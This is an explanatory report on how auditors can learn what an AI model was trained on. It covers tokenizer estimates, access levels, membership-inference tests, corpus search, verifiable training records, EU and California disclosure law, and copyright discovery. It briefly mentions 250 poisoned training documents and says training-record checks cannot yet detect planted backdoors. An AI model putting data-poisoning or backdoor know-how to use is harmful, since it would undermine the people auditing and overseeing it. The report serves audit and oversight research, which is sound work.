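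These estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. For the first Llama model, Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's data, whereas Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's. They suspect that Meta used a different mix of data for the tokenizer.

The method is much too imprecise to detect rare hazards. Writing on dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, so the two would be harder to separate than books and web pages. Even for books and web pages, the method's typical error is larger than the 0.94% of documents that the most lenient filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed from the main stage of training. The 250 poisoned documents were a far smaller share, about a hundredth of the method's error in its easiest case, which involved ten languages.

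A topic can show up in the tokenizer if it is common enough to get its own tokens. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that more than 40% of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary refer to pornography or online gambling. The paper also estimates that pages related to one performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data, based on the position of her name in the vocabulary. That is roughly 3,000 times the share of poisoned text in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

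## What records and deeper access would add

A developer could settle many of an auditor's questions by searching its own files. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model, and they distinguish two kinds of further access. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights, while outside-the-box access covers related material such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

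Full white-box access does not give an auditor a list of what the developer trained on. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of audit techniques, only outside-the-box access lets an auditor examine the data. The table starts from probability access and shows what each further level would add. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saved during training.

| Access | Contamination | Secrets | Dangerous data |
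|---|---|---|---|
| Probability access | Order test, and scores for chosen questions | Exact chance of extracting a known secret | Scores for texts the auditor already has |
| Weights | The same tests, plus tests that retrain the model | The same tests in private, with no refusals or filters | Fine-tuning to see whether a missing ability is absent or suppressed |
| Checkpoints or reference models | Change in the loss on the questions during one stage of training | How far training raised a secret's probability | Comparison of models trained with and without the material |
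| Searchable corpus | Copies of the questions, with a count | Whether a known secret is there, and how often | Known documents, phrases or file hashes |
| Supervised inspection of the data | Rewordings and translations, and how they got in | Secrets that nobody knew to look for | Coverage of a topic, and what a filter missed |

Even one checkpoint can help a good deal, because the auditor can use it as a baseline in place of an older model and check whether the loss then fell more on a benchmark's questions than on similar new ones. Reference models would give a more precise answer, but LiRA needs so many that few developers would train them for an audit.

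Auditors with access to the training data still need to query the model, because a password may appear in the corpus without the model ever being likely to write it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Someone checking for leaked secrets would want to search the data for secrets and query the model to learn which of them it reveals.

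### Cost, confidentiality and security

The main objection to deeper access is that auditors could leak the model or other trade secrets, and people could use a leaked model to cause harm. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google also argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and suggest three ways to reduce the risk of leaks.

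Auditors could run their tests on the developer's servers, through an interface that never hands over the weights. In one version, the auditor writes the tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. This seems well suited to questions about training data, since an auditor who wants to know whether an exam is in the corpus needs only a count and a few excerpts, not the full text. Tests on the weights are harder to allow safely, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values.

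Auditors could also work on the developer's premises. There is an expensive precedent for this: the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. The remaining protection is legal, such as the confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules that financial auditors already work under. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. They concede that, without help from the law, a developer may find it harder to enforce its rules on visiting auditors than on its own staff.

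These answers mostly concern theft of the model. A training corpus also contains other people's private records, and possibly material that is illegal to view. The LAION-5B case shows that hash searches can deal with known illegal images, but an inspector who reads documents freely will see personal data that nobody agreed to show them.

### Open-weight models and active reconstruction

For open-weight models, an outside auditor has the access described in the second row of the table without the developer's help. But most companies that publish weights don't publish the training data, so the auditor still has to infer what was in it.

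The weights do allow tests that change the model. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, train the model further to reproduce the suspect texts and then measure how well it does. They expect a model to reconstruct a text more easily if it has trained on that text before. The procedure, published in February 2026, works as follows:

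1. Give the model roughly the first half of each suspect text and collect 32 continuations.
2. Compare each continuation with eight endings, the real one and seven from other suspect texts, and reward it according to its closest match.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make the better-rewarded continuations more likely, and repeat. For pretraining data, 30 rounds were enough.
4. Collect new continuations and score each text by how closely they match its real ending.

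The seven false endings limit what the model learns during the test. If it were rewarded only for the real ending, it could learn that ending whether or not it was in the original data. When Yin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the AUC fell as training went on.

A second version of the method starts from an ordinary membership score, such as Min-K%, and converts it into a rough probability p that the text is a member:

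expected reward = p × (best match among all eight endings) + (1 − p) × (best match among the seven false ones)

If a first score suggests that a text is a member, the model is trained more towards that text's real ending. This sharpens the signal if the score is right, but if the score favours older texts, the result will carry the same bias.

The second version did better than existing tests on most sets. How much that means depends on the texts.

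| Test set | Members / non-members | Active reconstruction | Sampling without retraining | Best probability-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Older books / books from 2023 | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
| WikiMIA-24 Hard | Earlier / later versions of the same Wikipedia articles | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
| arXiv papers | Up to April 2023 / after 2025 | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
| AIME problems | 2021 to 2024 / 2025 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
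| Olympiad problems | Random split | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |

The highest AUC, 0.924, comes from papers written years apart, and BookMIA has the flaw that let a blind baseline beat the tests on it. The paired article versions in WikiMIA-24 Hard are the closest to matched pretraining texts here, and they gave an AUC of 0.606. The best ordinary tests reached about the same AUC on OLMo 2's pretraining data, though the comparison is loose because the models and texts differ. Even paired versions may differ in ways that reveal which is which, since the later one can mention newer events.

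Only the olympiad problems were randomly split into members and non-members. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on those members, which makes detection easier, and the reference score did just as well. That score compared the fine-tuned model with its base model, the kind of comparison a developer could make possible by sharing a single checkpoint.

Yin and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.984 for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, with Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions to the same problems as non-members. A test could do well there by detecting which of the two the model had learned to imitate, without identifying any particular solution as training data.

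*G-Drift MIA*, by Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), also needs the weights and has a similar weakness. The method adjusts the model once to make a text less probable, then measures how far the model's internal values move. The researchers report large improvements over earlier tests, but they had fine-tuned the models on the members, and their non-members were either facts from after the models' training or plausible wrong answers. A model may react differently to a false statement even if it never trained on the true one.

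Active reconstruction may well extract more signal than passive tests. So far, though, it has reached an AUC of about 0.6 on well-matched pretraining text, and that result required retraining the model on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

### Looking a text up

With a searchable corpus, the auditor can look up whether a text appears in the training data instead of inferring it. Shi and colleagues checked their non-members with infini-gram, a search system that can count a run of words of any length in a very large collection. They built an index of the full training data for each size of OLMo 2.

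Infini-gram uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "leaves at seven on winter mornings" are therefore next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. The program finds each end of this block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. The distance between the two ends is the number of occurrences.

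Searching the training corpus for an exact sentence returns a count of matches instead of a membership score, so the auditor doesn't need a threshold, comparison texts or an estimate of the false positive rate.

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, built OLMoTrace on the same kind of index, but its search starts from a model's reply. It marks the passages in the reply that occur word for word in the training data and links to the documents that contain them. Yin and colleagues used it to confirm that their later arXiv papers were not in Olmo 3's pretraining data. As with an exact completion, a match doesn't show which document the model learned the words from.

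Exact search finds a benchmark question with one changed word if the auditor searches for shorter runs of words, but it won't find a French translation. To find translations, someone has to inspect the data or search it by meaning. A search for dangerous biology needs a list of terms, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter, and will also return a lot of harmless biology.

A search can also reveal to the developer the secret that the auditor is looking for. If the secret is a long random key, the auditor could send a hash of it for the developer to compare with hashes of strings in its data. Hashing wouldn't protect a nine-digit number, because the developer could hash all one billion possibilities and find the match.

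All of this assumes the developer has indexed everything it trained on, but a company under investigation would have a reason to leave something out.

### Training records that a verifier can check

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to test whether a declared dataset produced a given model. The developer has to prepare for the check before training.

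**Commitment.** The developer computes a hash of each training text, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )

The seed then determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training texts. Changing one character in one text gives a different seed and an unrelated order. As far as anyone knows, the developer therefore cannot find a second, cleaner dataset that would fit the same training run.

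The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training, as most developers already do, and later gives them to the verifier along with the data and the code.

**Sampling.** The verifier takes about 1% of the texts from each segment of the training run and computes:

memorization = average loss on held-out texts − loss on the sampled text

Models briefly memorize text they have just trained on and then partly forget it, so this value should, on average, peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text. If it doesn't, the record is suspect.

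**Retraining.** The verifier repeats a few segments, chosen at random or because they look odd, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded checkpoints.

The sampling checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and retraining adds to that. Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of text. It detected a false record made by joining two separate training runs, and another that included fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones. It could also detect when the developer had skipped even a small part of the declared data.

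Undeclared additions are harder to catch, and they matter most in an audit. The verifier can't sample a text that isn't on the list, so only retraining can reveal it, through a difference in the weights. In the main experiment, retraining detected the change when the developer had secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, about 25 million tokens by the paper's figures for the training run. The 1,040 GSM8K problems that Shi and colleagues used as members come to about 217,000 tokens, less than a hundredth as many.

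Choi and colleagues say that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. A leaked exam, one file with a password and 250 poisoned documents are small enough for it to miss. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance. A developer might hide an addition by reporting false training settings, and the researchers have not proved that their checks catch every possible attack.

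There are also practical obstacles, since the verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training run and sees the developer's data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes and keep the full files on a secure computer that both sides trust.

Even so, such a record would help detect large omissions, such as a whole undeclared library of books. It would also reveal later tampering. If a company deleted an embarrassing file from its archive after someone sued, the remaining files would no longer produce the seed it had used.

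### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the details. The summary covers every stage of training, but only in broad terms:

- For text that the company scraped from the web, it lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies may list fewer.
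- It names a public dataset only if that dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- It gives the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens".
- It describes in general terms how the company removed illegal content.

These disclosures won't tell an exam's maker much. A file of 1,000 questions will never reach the 3% threshold, and listing a domain such as github.com doesn't show whether a company used the benchmark, because the domain holds millions of other files. The section on illegal content doesn't cover a paper on growing pathogens, which is usually legal to own. A publisher may learn that a company scraped its website, but not which articles the company used. If a domain isn't on the list, the Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped it, but this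 is voluntary.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search found only five summaries published by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand more than the public sees. Its powers took effect on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request a company's technical documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (text reproduced by Springlex). Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request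 access through an interface or other technical means, including source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Article 92 concerns access to the model. A request for training data would more naturally rest on Article 91, and the Office would have to show that it needed the data to check compliance with the Act. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine. The Office has said that it will not check whether a company used a particular work, so an author cannot ask it whether a model was trained on their book.

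The Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies and to use formal powers only when those are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's guidance *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Employees of AI companies can also report violations through a confidential channel, which may be the most likely way for the Office to learn of a small omission from a dataset.

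California's training data transparency law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary has to cover the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The law doesn't require a list of works or give outsiders a right to search the data. A statement that some datasets contain personal information would be true of almost any model trained on the web, and a person couldn't use it to find out whether their medical record was included.

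### Discovery in copyright suits

A lawsuit can give outsiders much more access to a company's files. Through a process called discovery, each side in a US civil case can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A publisher's lawyers may obtain dataset lists, download logs and internal messages, and may sometimes be allowed to search the training data.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court relied on documents and admissions, which shows how little a membership test may matter once such records are available. The June 2025 ruling describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, bought and scanned others, and trained models on selections from the resulting library. Tests on the finished model could not have established where the copies came from, and the O'Reilly audit of GPT-4o had the same limit. The ruling also treats keeping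 a book in the library and training on it as separate acts, so a download log alone would not prove membership.

Searching the training data is slow even under court supervision. In November 2024, lawyers for the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* told the court in their case against OpenAI that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines OpenAI provided. They said OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of the results, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the plaintiffs had requested.

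Only someone with a legal claim that survives the early stages of a case can use discovery, which rules out most benchmark makers and safety researchers. Courts also commonly order the parties to keep what they find confidential, so even if the plaintiffs learn exactly which texts a developer used, everyone else still has to query the model.
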